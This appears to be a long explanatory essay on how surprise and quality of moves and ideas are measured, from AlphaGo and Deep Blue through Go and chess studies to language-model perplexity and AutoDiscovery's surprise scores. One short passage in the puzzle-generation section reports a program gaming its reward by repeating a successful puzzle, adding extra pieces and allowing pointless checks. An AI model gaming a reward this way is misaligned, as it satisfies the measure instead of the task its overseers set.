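Two games later, in game 4, Lee was behind when he played a move that AlphaGo had rated unlikely. At move 78, he wedged a white stone between black stones in the centre. AlphaGo answered badly, and its estimate of its own chances fell only several moves later. Lee won the game, his only victory in the match. Google DeepMind reports the same probability for this move as for move 37, 1 in 10,000, so its surprisal was also 13.3 bits. Go players soon named it the Touch of God, and the London Review of Books (2016) called it probably now the most talked-about move in the history of the game.

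The search formula suggests why AlphaGo was unprepared for move 78. A reply with a tiny P gets almost no bonus, so the search spends little time on it unless early results look promising. AlphaGo probably missed move 78 because it gave unusual moves a low P, which its search also had to overcome to find move 37. This cannot be the whole explanation, since AlphaGo made its mistake at move 79, when move 78 was already on the board.

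Stronger programs evaluate move 78 less favorably than the commentators did. By most accounts, their analysis shows that a correct reply to the wedge would have kept AlphaGo ahead, and the move worked because AlphaGo could not handle it.

Both moves were equally improbable according to the same model, and both thrilled professionals, but nobody concluded from move 78 that Lee had gained a new ability. People already knew how strong he was and took the move as a great player's inspiration. They knew much less about AlphaGo, so they inferred far more from a single move. Move 78 did reveal a weakness in AlphaGo that its earlier wins had hidden.

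### Deep Blue's rook move

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million chess positions a second, played a six-game rematch in New York against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Kasparov won the first game. Near the end, in a losing position, Deep Blue moved a rook to the square d1, where it did nothing to slow Kasparov's advancing pawns. After his next move, the IBM team resigned.

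Murray Campbell, one of the machine's builders, explains the move in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, a radio report by Foo (2014). Deep Blue had been calculating a move that would prolong the game and switched to a different one at the last second. "Due to a bug in the program, unfortunately, it had played a random move," he says. His colleague Feng-hsiung Hsu gives more detail in the book *Behind Deep Blue*. Deep Blue had been going to play a different rook move. The same bug, in the handling of the clock, had already made a smaller version of the machine give away a pawn in a training game, and the team fixed it on the night after game 1. In the online discussion *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, the chess programmer Hyatt first called the story nonsense, but accepted that there had been a bug when another participant quoted Hsu's book. Some accounts describe the move as a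 fail-safe for when the program could not settle on a choice, rather than a random move, but under either explanation it did not come from deep calculation.

Accounts differ on how Kasparov interpreted the move. In the best-known version, from the statistician Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Kasparov could not explain the move and decided that Deep Blue must have found a forced loss 20 or more moves ahead and chosen this way to delay it. Boyd (2015) quotes the book as saying he concluded that "the counterintuitive play must be a sign of superior intelligence". Silver suggests that this shook Kasparov's confidence and led him to lose the match. If this account is right, the move was a clear false alarm, because the best player in the world mistook a bug for a leap in ability.

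Kasparov denies it. His aide Mig Greengard told Foo that Kasparov found the idea ridiculous and said the move had no effect on him. In his book *Deep Thinking* (reviewed in Collins (2017), *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*), Kasparov says he dismissed the rook move as one of the inexplicable things that computers do when they are lost.

The evidence from 1997 mostly favours Kasparov. In *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, their report on the match, Schaeffer and Plaat describe him as exuberant after game 1 and write that the machine had played just as he expected. They do not mention the rook move. However, Campbell had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night trying to work out the logic of the move. Friedel (2014), in *The Man vs. The Machine documentary*, provides some support for this by reprinting the grandmaster John Nunn's 1997 notes on the game, which refer readers to "Frederic's piece"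 for an analysis of the rook move that Deep Blue did not play. Frederic Friedel was Kasparov's computer adviser, so the team probably did study the question. That does not show that the move fooled Kasparov, and Campbell himself offers its effect on him only as a theory. Kasparov's denials came many years later, when hindsight may have coloured them and he had good reason to avoid looking foolish.

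The bug is well established, but it is less certain that Kasparov misread the move. If his account is true, he avoided mistaking the move for a new capability because he knew how chess programs behave in lost positions. A grandmaster who had never played a computer might not have had that explanation.

### The game that did shock Kasparov

Kasparov's knowledge of computers misled him the next day. In game 2 he left some pawns where he thought a program would take them, expecting active play in return. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns and then put a bishop on a central square, which shut down his counterplay. Kasparov could not believe that a machine had found this on its own, and after game 3 he suggested that human players might have been making the moves.

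This time the surprise reflected a real advance. Nunn noted that most programs, including the strong commercial program Fritz, took the pawns immediately. Move 37 is seldom compared with other systems' choices in this way. Friedel ran a broader comparison, and in *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997), a New York Times article, he reports that Fritz found 80% of Deep Blue's moves in the match within about a minute and most of the others in six to eight hours, but never found perhaps 1% of them. The article also describes how the IBM team had spent months with the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, turning his criticisms of the machine's play into code. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* explains that one lesson was to build up pieces behind pawns and choose the right time to open the line, and that Deep Blue used this threat to keep Kasparov on the defensive.

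Still, Kasparov overstated its importance. A week after the match he said that the moment could mark a revolution in computer science and earn the team a Nobel Prize. Hyatt posted the log of Deep Blue's search for the bishop move, which showed that the machine had rated the pawn-hunting queen move highest until a deeper search lowered its value. Hyatt's own program made the same switch in about half a minute on later hardware. Albert Silver (2015), in *Deep Blue's cheating move*, ran leading chess programs on the position one move earlier. They chose the same pawn exchange as Deep Blue, but also found that the queen move would have kept a strong advantage if White followed it with the bishop move instead of grabbing pawns. As with move 37, the surprising move was very good, but it was one of several that would have worked.

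Kasparov's respect for the machine may then have lost him half a point. He resigned game 2 in a position where analysts soon found a draw by perpetual check, a series of checks that the opponent cannot escape. Deep Blue had allowed the draw because the line ran deeper than its search. In Campbell's view, Kasparov missed it because he assumed that Deep Blue could not make such a mistake. Greengard, who rejects Campbell's theory about the rook move, agrees with him on this point, and Collins reports much the same from Kasparov's book. One excellent decision had led Kasparov to overestimate the program's accuracy. He lost the match by 3½ to 2½, and a draw in game 2 would have tied it if the other results had stayed the same.

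### What a single move can establish

The evidence for AlphaGo's strength is its results, and it would be the same if AlphaGo had won the same games with a routine move at move 37. If Lee had been so much stronger that AlphaGo had only a 10% chance of winning each game, AlphaGo would have won at least four games out of five about once in 2,200 matches, so the 4–1 score all but rules that out. The score is weaker evidence that AlphaGo was the better player, because it would do at least that well against an equal player 19% of the time. But an improved version later won 60 out of 60 online games against strong professionals. If the players had been equal, the chance of that would have been less than one in a billion billion.

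A single move can also refute a general claim, such as the common belief that a program trained on human games could only imitate human play. For move 37 to refute this belief, it had to be a good move that humans would hardly ever play, and AlphaGo had to have chosen it for its merits. The policy network's estimate supports the claim that humans would hardly ever play it, KataGo's analysis supports the claim that it was good, and the way AlphaGo's search works supports the claim that it was chosen for its merits. Deep Blue's rook move was only unlikely for a human, and commentators' reactions could not have revealed that it failed the other two conditions. The machine's builders had to look for the fault to find out why it had moved the rook.

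## Large-scale studies of unexpected moves in Go and chess

Researchers can apply the two checks on move 37 to millions of other moves. A human-move model, a program trained on human games, estimates how likely a person was to play each move, which gives the move's surprisal. A program stronger than any human estimates how much the move helped or harmed the player's chance of winning. Few other fields have either tool. For example, nobody can look up the probability that a chemist in 1990 would have tried a certain reaction, and no program can reliably grade a scientific hypothesis in a second.

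Every move can be plotted using both numbers, with surprise on one axis and quality on the other. The table gives an example from each corner of the plot.

| | People often play it | People rarely play it |
|---|---|---|
| **Good move** | Recapturing after the opponent takes a piece | AlphaGo's move 37 |
| **Poor move** | A natural attack that throws away an advantage | The pawn that a smaller version of Deep Blue gave away because of a bug |

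*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) includes a chess position in which most players would capture with a rook to press the attack on Black's king. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, instead moves its queen to the back row and regroups on the other side of the board. This is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

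Expert surprise identifies unexpected moves but doesn't distinguish the good ones from the poor ones. It also misses strength that comes from ordinary moves. A program that never made a mistake and always chose the most natural of the good moves could beat every human without playing a surprising move.

### Predicting what people will play

The best-known model of human moves in chess is Maia, which learned from games on the website Lichess. It has nine versions, each for players of a different strength. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* (Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues) reports that Maia predicts a player's exact move up to 53% of the time, compared with about 43% for Leela, an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero, and about 38% for the top engine Stockfish. Strong engines predict people less well because they look for the best move, which people often miss. *Aligning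 Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) found that letting Maia search ahead made its predictions worse.

Later models have improved on this only slowly. *Otter* (2026) reports 55.2% for a new model, against 53.3% for Maia's successor, Maia-2. Part of the remaining error comes from the conditions of play, such as time pressure. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) reports that a model that takes the clock into account beat the newer Maia-3 by 1.3 percentage points overall, but by 4.9 points when players were nearly out of time.

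As with AlphaGo's policy network, these figures don't show how accurate the model is about rare moves, which matter most for measuring surprise. The model may also lack some human blind spots. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) looked for known biases in Maia's play and found that Maia, like people, favors captures and checks. People also tend to overlook retreats, but Maia avoided them no more than Leela did. Maia may therefore underestimate how much a good retreat would surprise a person.

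A model of average players also predicts poorly what will surprise an expert. In Go, KataGo's developers have released a network, described in *KataGo v1.15.x*, that users can set to imitate play at a particular rank or professional play from any period back to 1800. Researchers can use it to roughly estimate which players a move would have surprised.

### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

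The largest study of novelty and quality together concerns human moves. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by Go professionals from 1950 to 2021. They used KataGo to judge quality:

decision quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

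with both win rates in per cent. If KataGo's choice would have given a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gave 52%, the move scores 97.

The researchers measured a game's novelty by finding the first move at which its sequence of moves differed from every earlier game in the database. They then subtracted that move's number from 60, the last move they examined. A game that first departed from all earlier games on its tenth move scores 50.

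Go players' decision quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and other superhuman programs appeared. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Before the programs appeared, novel moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after controlling for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which narrowed the gap to 0.09 points.

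Novelty was therefore a sign of a slightly worse move for most of the period, and almost no sign of quality afterwards. The players' novel moves improved a great deal, but novelty alone was still not evidence that a move was better than usual.

Novelty in this study is also only a rough measure of surprise. By move 21, 99% of games have diverged from all earlier games, so nearly every game contains a novel move, and many of these moves would not surprise an opponent. A model that predicts human moves would separate the unusual ones from ordinary moves that happen to complete a new sequence.

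One rival explanation is that players memorised the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this and found that the quality of human moves improved even among the roughly 60% that differed from KataGo's choice. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, though memorising is hardly feasible there because the positions are nearly always new. Replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's choices improved too. Adding 600,000 moves from games between programs to the earlier record barely changed the rise in novelty. Memorisation may still explain part of the improvement. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often human moves match those of a program like AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's self-taught successor, and suggests that people copy the programs' solutions.

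A before-and-after comparison can't show that the programs caused the improvement, or that players improved because they tried new moves. Shin and colleagues leave the link between novelty and quality open. The review *Computers and chess masters* describes better evidence about the programs, a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to them, did not improve significantly, while their peers did. It also reports that a separate study by Choi and colleagues found a similar rise in quality: about two percentage points in under two years. Neither result shows that trying new moves made players better.

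### How much the openings changed

Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, covers a much longer period, using 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024. He sorted the games by their first two moves and measured how much the mix of openings shifted from one period to the next. The shift spiked in 2018 but soon returned to its pre-AlphaGo level. No new family of openings appeared, and the 2018 change was small compared with the burst of experimentation in Japan in the early 1930s.

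Beheim's result qualifies what Shin and colleagues found, but doesn't contradict it. Players can begin in the usual way and then do something new on move 15, which Beheim's main measure would miss. He accepts that many standard sequences have changed, but thinks the change was incremental.

Beheim also points out that AlphaGo's play would have been revolutionary to players in 1916 but was not necessarily so to players in 2016. Human theory had already moved towards the openings that programs later preferred. How much a program surprises experts therefore depends on both its strength and how far human practice has come when it appears.

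Chess shows the same convergence. AlphaZero had seen no human games, yet McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human concepts and what it had learned. Beheim adds that it came to prefer many of the usual human first moves, in roughly the same proportions. Its first moves alone would therefore not have surprised anyone, even though it was far stronger than any human player.

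Chess professionals also look for surprising moves. A novelty is the first move that departs from all recorded games, and *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines* (2016) notes that professionals use engines every day to look for strong ones. A player who finds one while preparing can make the opponent solve an unfamiliar problem with the clock running. Most moves that nobody has played are bad, so players use engines mainly to reject candidates.

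An engine's rating doesn't fully describe how useful a novelty will be. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (Barthelemy, 2025) shows that positions with similar ratings can differ greatly in how hard they are to play. It measured difficulty by the number of reasonable alternatives along the best line of play, and found that everyone except experts struggled when there were many. Because the rating assumes near-perfect play, a novelty rated as equal may still be an excellent practical choice against a human opponent.

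### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues wanted to find good ideas that humans lacked without waiting for AlphaZero to surprise someone. They searched AlphaZero's neural network for "concepts", which they represented as directions in the network's internal activity. To find one, they took positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed, then looked for a direction that scored higher throughout the line of play AlphaZero chose than in the lines it rejected.

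This produced many candidate concepts, and two filters removed most of them. To test whether a concept was useful, Schut and colleagues took an early version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right moves in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The filter for novelty compared AlphaZero's games with games by human grandmasters. Schut and colleagues fed 17,184 positions from each set through the network and extracted the basic patterns of activity that each set produced. They then tried to rebuild each concept v from either set of patterns:

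novelty = (error when rebuilding v from human games) − (error when rebuilding v from AlphaZero's games)

They kept a concept only if this number was positive regardless of how many patterns they used, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. After seeing AlphaZero's solutions, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

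| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, worse on 2 and the same on 3. If the training had made no difference, the chance of at least 8 improvements among the 10 concepts that changed would have been about 5%, so luck is an unlikely explanation but still a possible one.

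The grandmasters may also have learned to distrust the natural move after seeing a dozen strange solutions, whatever the concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players of this level are less prone to it because they look for non-obvious ideas all the time. A comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped show whether this happened. The researchers made this comparison only with the AI student, which learned much less from random positions.

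In this study, the "correct" answer was AlphaZero's move. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that in the final test grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, which counted as a failure.

One of the puzzles also shows a weakness in plotting moves one at a time. A grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further to provoke a pawn move, then brought it back to that natural square. Humans know this trick well, so a model of human moves might not give it a very low probability. The surprising part is the reason for the trick, which is that White can sacrifice the queen several moves later, but only if Black's pawn has moved. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever" after seeing the calculations. To measure this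 kind of surprise, a model would have to predict whole plans.

### Moves that people call brilliant

People call a move "brilliant" when it is both hard to find and effective. Zaidi and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess*, collected 820 moves that Lichess users had marked with two exclamation marks, the usual sign for brilliance. They ran the chess engines Leela and Maia on each position, with searches of 10 to 100,000 positions, and trained a neural network to tell these moves from others.

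The network was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simpler classifier that used only Leela's estimated chances of winning was right 61% of the time, so a move's quality alone explains little of why people find it brilliant. Brilliant moves tended to look poor in a small search and better as the search grew. When Zaidi and Guerzhoy set Maia's evaluation of a move to the lowest possible value and left Leela's unchanged, the network's brilliance rating for the move rose, but only by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

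The 79% comes from a test that gives brilliant moves and other moves equal weight. In the full collection, annotators labeled only about 12% of the annotated moves brilliant. If the network made errors at the same rates there, about 39% of the moves it flagged would have that label. The annotators were anonymous users, and experts may have different taste.

### Puzzles designed to be counter-intuitive

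Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, went a step further and rewarded a program for producing surprise. The program composes chess positions with a single winning move, and earns its reward only if the move is also counter-intuitive. To measure this, they compared what an engine sees in a shallow search, as a stand-in for human intuition, with what it sees in a deep one. Selkee, Rissanen and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models*, give the formula:

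score = 0.8 × d/50 − 0.1 × v/9

Here d is the search depth, up to 50, at which Stockfish first finds the solution, and v is the value of any piece the move captures, from 1 for a pawn to 9 for a queen. A move counts as counter-intuitive if its score is above 0.1. This requires a depth of at least 7 for a move that captures nothing and at least 13 for one that takes a queen. Captures require more depth because people look at them first.

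Feng and colleagues tuned the weights on 84 hand-labelled positions, then tested the score on 41 others. The score ranked the counter-intuitive ones higher with an average precision of 0.74, where 1 is perfect and a random order would give about 0.5. With this reward, the share of the program's positions with a unique, counter-intuitive solution rose from 0.22% to 2.5%.

The program also raised its score in ways unrelated to creativity. It repeated one successful puzzle, added extra queens and knights, and let the defender give pointless checks that made the position harder for the engine. The researchers had to add rules against these tricks.

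Eight strong players rated 40 puzzles from 0 to 3 without knowing where each came from. Ten came from chess books, ten from Lichess, ten directly from the program, and ten from a booklet of AI puzzles that experienced players had helped select.

| Source | Creative | Fun | Counter-intuitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booklet | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.12 |
| Chess books | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.05 |
| Program, no human selection | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.98 |
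| Lichess | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.70 |

All 40 puzzles had passed the automatic test for counter-intuitiveness, but the players saw clear differences between them. The formula therefore captures only part of what surprises people. The booklet's lead over the books in counter-intuitiveness is small compared with the spread of the ratings, and probably owes something to human selection. Without that selection, the program's puzzles scored below the books on all three measures.

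Selkee and colleagues trained a different kind of program and found that surprise and soundness can move in opposite directions. One round of training raised the share of positions with a single solution from 44% to 66%, but the share of those that were counter-intuitive fell from 0.93% to 0.36%. In another round, the counter-intuitive share rose to 2.2% and the share with a single solution fell to 38%.

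### Fields without a strong engine

In all these studies, surprise identifies a departure from human habit, but researchers need an independent measure of quality to tell whether it was an improvement. Feng and colleagues think their comparison of shallow and deep search could carry over to automated theorem proving and language models, and Zaidi and Guerzhoy suggest mathematics. How well this works in other fields will depend on what can replace the game engine as the measure of quality.

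In mathematics, a proof checker can establish that a surprising proof is correct, but not that the theorem was worth proving. In the laboratory sciences, experiments can test the quality of a surprising idea, as engines do for moves in Go and chess, though one result may take months. In literature or political strategy, the experts who were surprised often also judge the quality, so the measures of surprise and quality are no longer independent. An expert who dislikes an unfamiliar idea may rate it as both surprising and bad.

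The human-move model also has no easy equivalent in science. *Maia-2* (2024) reports training its model on 169 million games, each of which records every choice in order. Scientists publish their results but seldom the options they considered and rejected. Some researchers therefore use language models to estimate how surprising a scientific claim is.

Even in games, the judge has to be stronger than the player it judges. KataGo can grade professionals because it plays far better than they do, but in March 2016 no program could have evaluated move 37 better than AlphaGo itself. People at the time had to rely on the results of the games. When an AI system surpasses every available judge in a field without such results, experts may be surprised years before anyone can tell whether the system was right.

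## Surprise computed by language models

A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, so researchers can calculate how improbable any piece of text is under the model. They can also ask a model the same question dozens of times before and after showing it some evidence, and compare the answers. If either method reproduced experts' reactions, researchers could use it to measure surprise at thousands of scientific results for which no expert had recorded a forecast. Models that predict human moves serve roughly the same purpose in Go and chess.

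### How AutoDiscovery scores a surprise

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, describe a system that searches a dataset for surprising findings without a research question from the user. Language models propose a hypothesis, write and run code to test it, and analyse the result. The system then uses Bayesian surprise to choose which findings to follow up. It calculates the score in five steps:

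1. Ask a model n times whether the hypothesis is true, and count the yes answers (k₁).
2. Show the model the result of the test, ask n more times, and count the yes answers again (k₂).
3. Turn the counts into two Beta distributions, which describe uncertainty about a quantity between 0 and 1. Here the quantity is the probability that the data support the hypothesis.
4. Calculate the divergence between the later distribution and the earlier one.
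5. Count a surprise only if the mean has crossed one half, so that the model's answers now lean the other way.

The two distributions are

before: Beta(1 + k₁, 1 + n − k₁)

after: Beta(1 + k₁ + k₂, 1 + (n − k₁) + (n − k₂))

and the mean of Beta(a, b) is a/(a + b). Suppose the model answers yes 2 times out of 10 before the test and 9 times out of 10 after it. The distributions are Beta(3, 9) and Beta(12, 10), with means of 0.25 and 0.55. The divergence is about 2.4 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, or 3.5 bits. The mean has crossed one half, so the system counts a surprise.

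Strong surprises are hard to register because the later distribution includes the earlier answers. If none of the model's answers are yes before the test and 9 out of 10 are yes afterwards, the distributions are Beta(1, 11) and Beta(10, 12). The divergence is about 4.7 nats, almost twice as large as before, but the mean only rises from 0.08 to 0.45, so the system counts no surprise.

Agarwal and colleagues kept GPT-4o's earlier answers because its answers after seeing evidence seemed to ignore its initial belief. When they asked whether health is a strong predictor of lifespan, its answers gave a mean belief of 0.96. After they showed it 25 statements in favour and 25 against, the mean of its new answers was 0.51, close to the midpoint. Combining the two rounds by formula gave 0.74, which is closer to how a person with a firm belief would respond to mixed evidence.

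A February 2026 revision of the method has the model choose among five answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", because yes-or-no answers exaggerate moderate beliefs. It measures surprise by the change in the mean instead of the divergence, and the search reward now grows with the size of that change.

### Whether the same findings surprise people

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the system's surprises also surprise people. They ran separate searches guided by Bayesian surprise and by three simpler scores, which they got by asking the model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. Recruited raters then judged more than 500 hypotheses from these searches, with three raters for each. The table gives the average ratings, from 0 to 1.

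| Score that guided the search | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model asked whether it is surprising | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model asked whether it is interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model asked whether it is useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

About two-thirds of the system's surprises also surprised people (95% confidence interval 63% to 71%). Asking a model whether something is surprising worked much worse. Agreement between raters ranged from 0.51 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect, and was highest among those who knew the subject well. Bayesian surprise had no advantage in finding hypotheses that people thought interesting or useful.

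The paper overstates the raters' expertise by calling them domain experts. They had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics, computing, engineering or a natural science, but the project's datasets also covered economics and behavioural science. The median rater spent 20 minutes on 20 hypotheses. The result also held for raters who said they knew the subject well (62%), so lack of expertise doesn't explain it.

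The two-thirds figure is the share of the system's surprises that people also found surprising. It does not measure how many findings would have surprised people but left the model's answers unchanged. In most of the surprises, the model proposed a plausible hypothesis, then changed its answer from supported to unsupported when the data failed to back it up. People probably found many of these hypotheses plausible too, and a small or noisy dataset is enough to make a plausible hypothesis fail.

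The original system also counted some discoveries more than once. It asked the model about each hypothesis separately, so a finding that followed from an earlier one could count as a new surprise. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) corrected this in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* by first showing the model the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses and their results. In runs of 200 hypotheses, the average number of surprises fell from about 85 to 53. More than half of the original surprises disappeared, and some new ones appeared. Human experts made a similar but smaller correction, judging that earlier findings were relevant to 13 of 44 surprises in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

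### Unexpected combinations of ideas

AutoDiscovery's designers chose surprise as a guide partly because an earlier study had found that surprising papers tend to become influential. In that study, *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, Shi and Evans (2023) analyzed nearly 20 million biomedical papers, 540,000 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents. They described each paper by its subject keywords (its "content") and the journals it cited (its "context"), without using a language model.

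Shi and Evans's model places every keyword in an abstract space, close to the keywords it has appeared with before. It gives a high probability to combinations of keywords that are close together and popular, and does the same for journals. A new paper's novelty is the surprisal of its combination. When trained on earlier years, the model could tell a real combination of keywords from a random one more than 95% of the time.

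Biomedical papers with the most surprising content were twice as likely as a random paper to become hits, meaning they were among the most cited 10% of papers from their year. Those with the most surprising context were four times as likely. Papers with both were about five times as likely, and nearly half of them became hits, which is strong for a prediction that uses only information available at publication.

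Context novelty and content novelty are almost uncorrelated. A famous paper on software for searching DNA and protein databases was in the 97th percentile for context but only the 15th for content. Papers that won Nobel prizes had high content novelty and below-average context novelty. A single surprise score would therefore hide much of what makes a paper unusual. The data contain only published or patented work, so they omit the strange combinations that failed in the laboratory or that reviewers rejected.

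### Perplexing papers

Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, replaced keywords with the full text of abstracts. They measured perplexity, which is a model's average surprisal per word piece, converted back into a number of equally likely choices:

perplexity = 2^(average surprisal in bits)

A perplexity of 16 on a text means that a model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 16 equally likely word pieces. Zhang and Evans calculated perplexity for more than 2 million papers with five open models, testing each model only on papers that appeared after its training data ended.

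To check the measure, 11 scientists from different fields named papers that had surprised them and papers that had not. For OLMo-1B, the smallest of the newer models, the 33 surprising papers had an average perplexity of 21.8 and the 20 unsurprising ones 13.1. The difference is clear, but the scientists chose the examples themselves and probably picked extreme ones. They also named the papers after learning the results, so nobody knows what they would have predicted.

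A broader test used peer reviews of 8,005 conference papers. Reviewers used words such as "perhaps" and "might" more often for papers with higher perplexity. They also disagreed more in their ratings of these papers, although the gap between the highest and lowest rating grew significantly with perplexity for only two of the four models tested. Average ratings rose with perplexity, but the correlation was as low as 0.03. At that level, perplexity accounts for about a thousandth of the variation in ratings and is useless for judging a single paper.

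Perplexing papers did well and badly more often than other papers. For each increase of one in the logarithm of perplexity, the odds that a paper in the natural or social sciences appeared in the top 5% of journals by impact factor, a measure of how often a journal is cited, rose by at least 72%. The odds of the bottom 5% rose by at least 65%. Perplexing papers were more likely to win awards, and also more likely to be retracted. With the Llama-3-8B model, the averages were:

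| Group of papers | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| All original research | 9.15 |
| *Physics World*'s breakthroughs of 2024 | 11.02 |
| Retracted research | 12.09 |
| *Chemical & Engineering News*'s findings of 2024 | 12.19 |
| Work behind *Nature*'s ten people of 2024 | 12.25 |

Retracted papers were therefore about as perplexing as celebrated ones. Telling them apart takes a separate measure of quality, as does telling good unexpected moves in Go from bad ones. In the arts and humanities, however, more perplexing papers were less likely to appear in leading journals.

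### Wording and contamination

Perplexity measures how improbable the words are, so an ordinary idea expressed in strange words can have high perplexity. Zhang and Evans illustrate their method with an abstract about how liquids turn into glass. The model assigned the start of the word "distortions-sensitive" a probability of about 2 in a million, or 19 bits of surprisal. Some of that surprisal may reflect a new idea, but some surely comes from the awkward compound, which few writers would use.

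Zhang and Evans tested whether perplexity measures meaning rather than word choice by replacing up to ten words in each of 1,000 abstracts with synonyms. Perplexity changed by less than half a standard deviation, which they take as evidence that it measures meaning. But half a standard deviation is a large change next to a correlation of 0.03 with ratings. Swapping single words also leaves sentence structure and the conventions of a field intact. For example, research funded by the US National Institutes of Health had lower perplexity than research funded by US defence agencies. Zhang and Evans suggest that the defence agencies are better at backing surprising work, but medical abstracts may follow a more standard form.

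Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, notes that a model divides its probability among different ways of writing the same short answer, such as "Paris" and "PARIS". The correct answer can then look less probable than a wrong one that has only one common spelling. Katz instead asks the model for a rating from 1 to 5 and records the probability of each number. This avoids much of the problem, although the wording of the scale can still affect the result.

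Contamination is a danger because a model trained on a paper will predict its text too well. Using papers published after the training cutoff helps, but scientists often post drafts online months before journal publication. Widely discussed drafts are the most likely to enter the training data, so contamination would probably make important papers look less surprising than they were. AutoDiscovery has a milder version of this problem. Many of its datasets came from published studies, and a model that has memorized a study's findings will miss real surprises more often than it reports false ones.

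### Models and experts find different things hard

A model could also differ from experts because it predicts results better than they do. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took 200 recent neuroscience abstracts and made a second version of each with a different result. They counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. On average, models picked the original 81.4% of the time, compared with 63.4% for the 171 neuroscientists who took the same test. Several checks found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. For example, the models did no better on papers from early 2023, whose drafts were more likely to be in the training data, than on later ones.

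Models and neuroscientists mostly struggled with different abstracts, which suggests that they had different expectations. The correlation in which abstracts were difficult was 0.15 between a model and the human experts, compared with 0.75 between two models. Each abstract had only about five human answers, and the resulting noise lowers the correlation between models and experts, but it probably can't explain the whole gap.

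The high agreement between models also limits what a second model can add. In Zhang and Evans's study, the rank correlation between any two models' perplexity scores was at least 0.93, so scores from several models are far from independent measures of surprise.

### Why better models can be worse stand-ins

Zhang and Evans expect perplexity to become the best possible measure of surprise as models improve, but their data do not support this very well. Llama-3-8B, the largest model they used, was the worst at identifying papers whose reviewers expressed uncertainty, and the small OLMo-1B was the best.

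Research on reading gives stronger evidence against their expectation. People tend to spend longer on words with higher surprisal, so reading times can test whether a model's expectations resemble a person's. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) used reading times from 181 people who read stories and 10 who read newspaper editorials. They first predicted reading times from simple features such as word length, then added a model's surprisal and measured how much the prediction improved. They did this for 17 models from three families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

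In every family, the smallest model helped most in predicting people's reading, and each larger one helped less. This was despite larger models being better at predicting new text, as measured by average surprisal, which developers use to track progress in training. The errors were especially clear for names. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) gives the example of a sentence about the city where Elvis Presley was born. A large model gives "Tupelo" a high probability, while many readers don't know the answer and slow down. An English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by age 12, whereas Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion.

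Earlier studies had found the opposite, that better models fit reading times better. Both findings can be true, because the fit first improves with training and then declines. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, found that for most models the fit peaked after about two billion word pieces of training text, a tiny fraction of what large models are now trained on.

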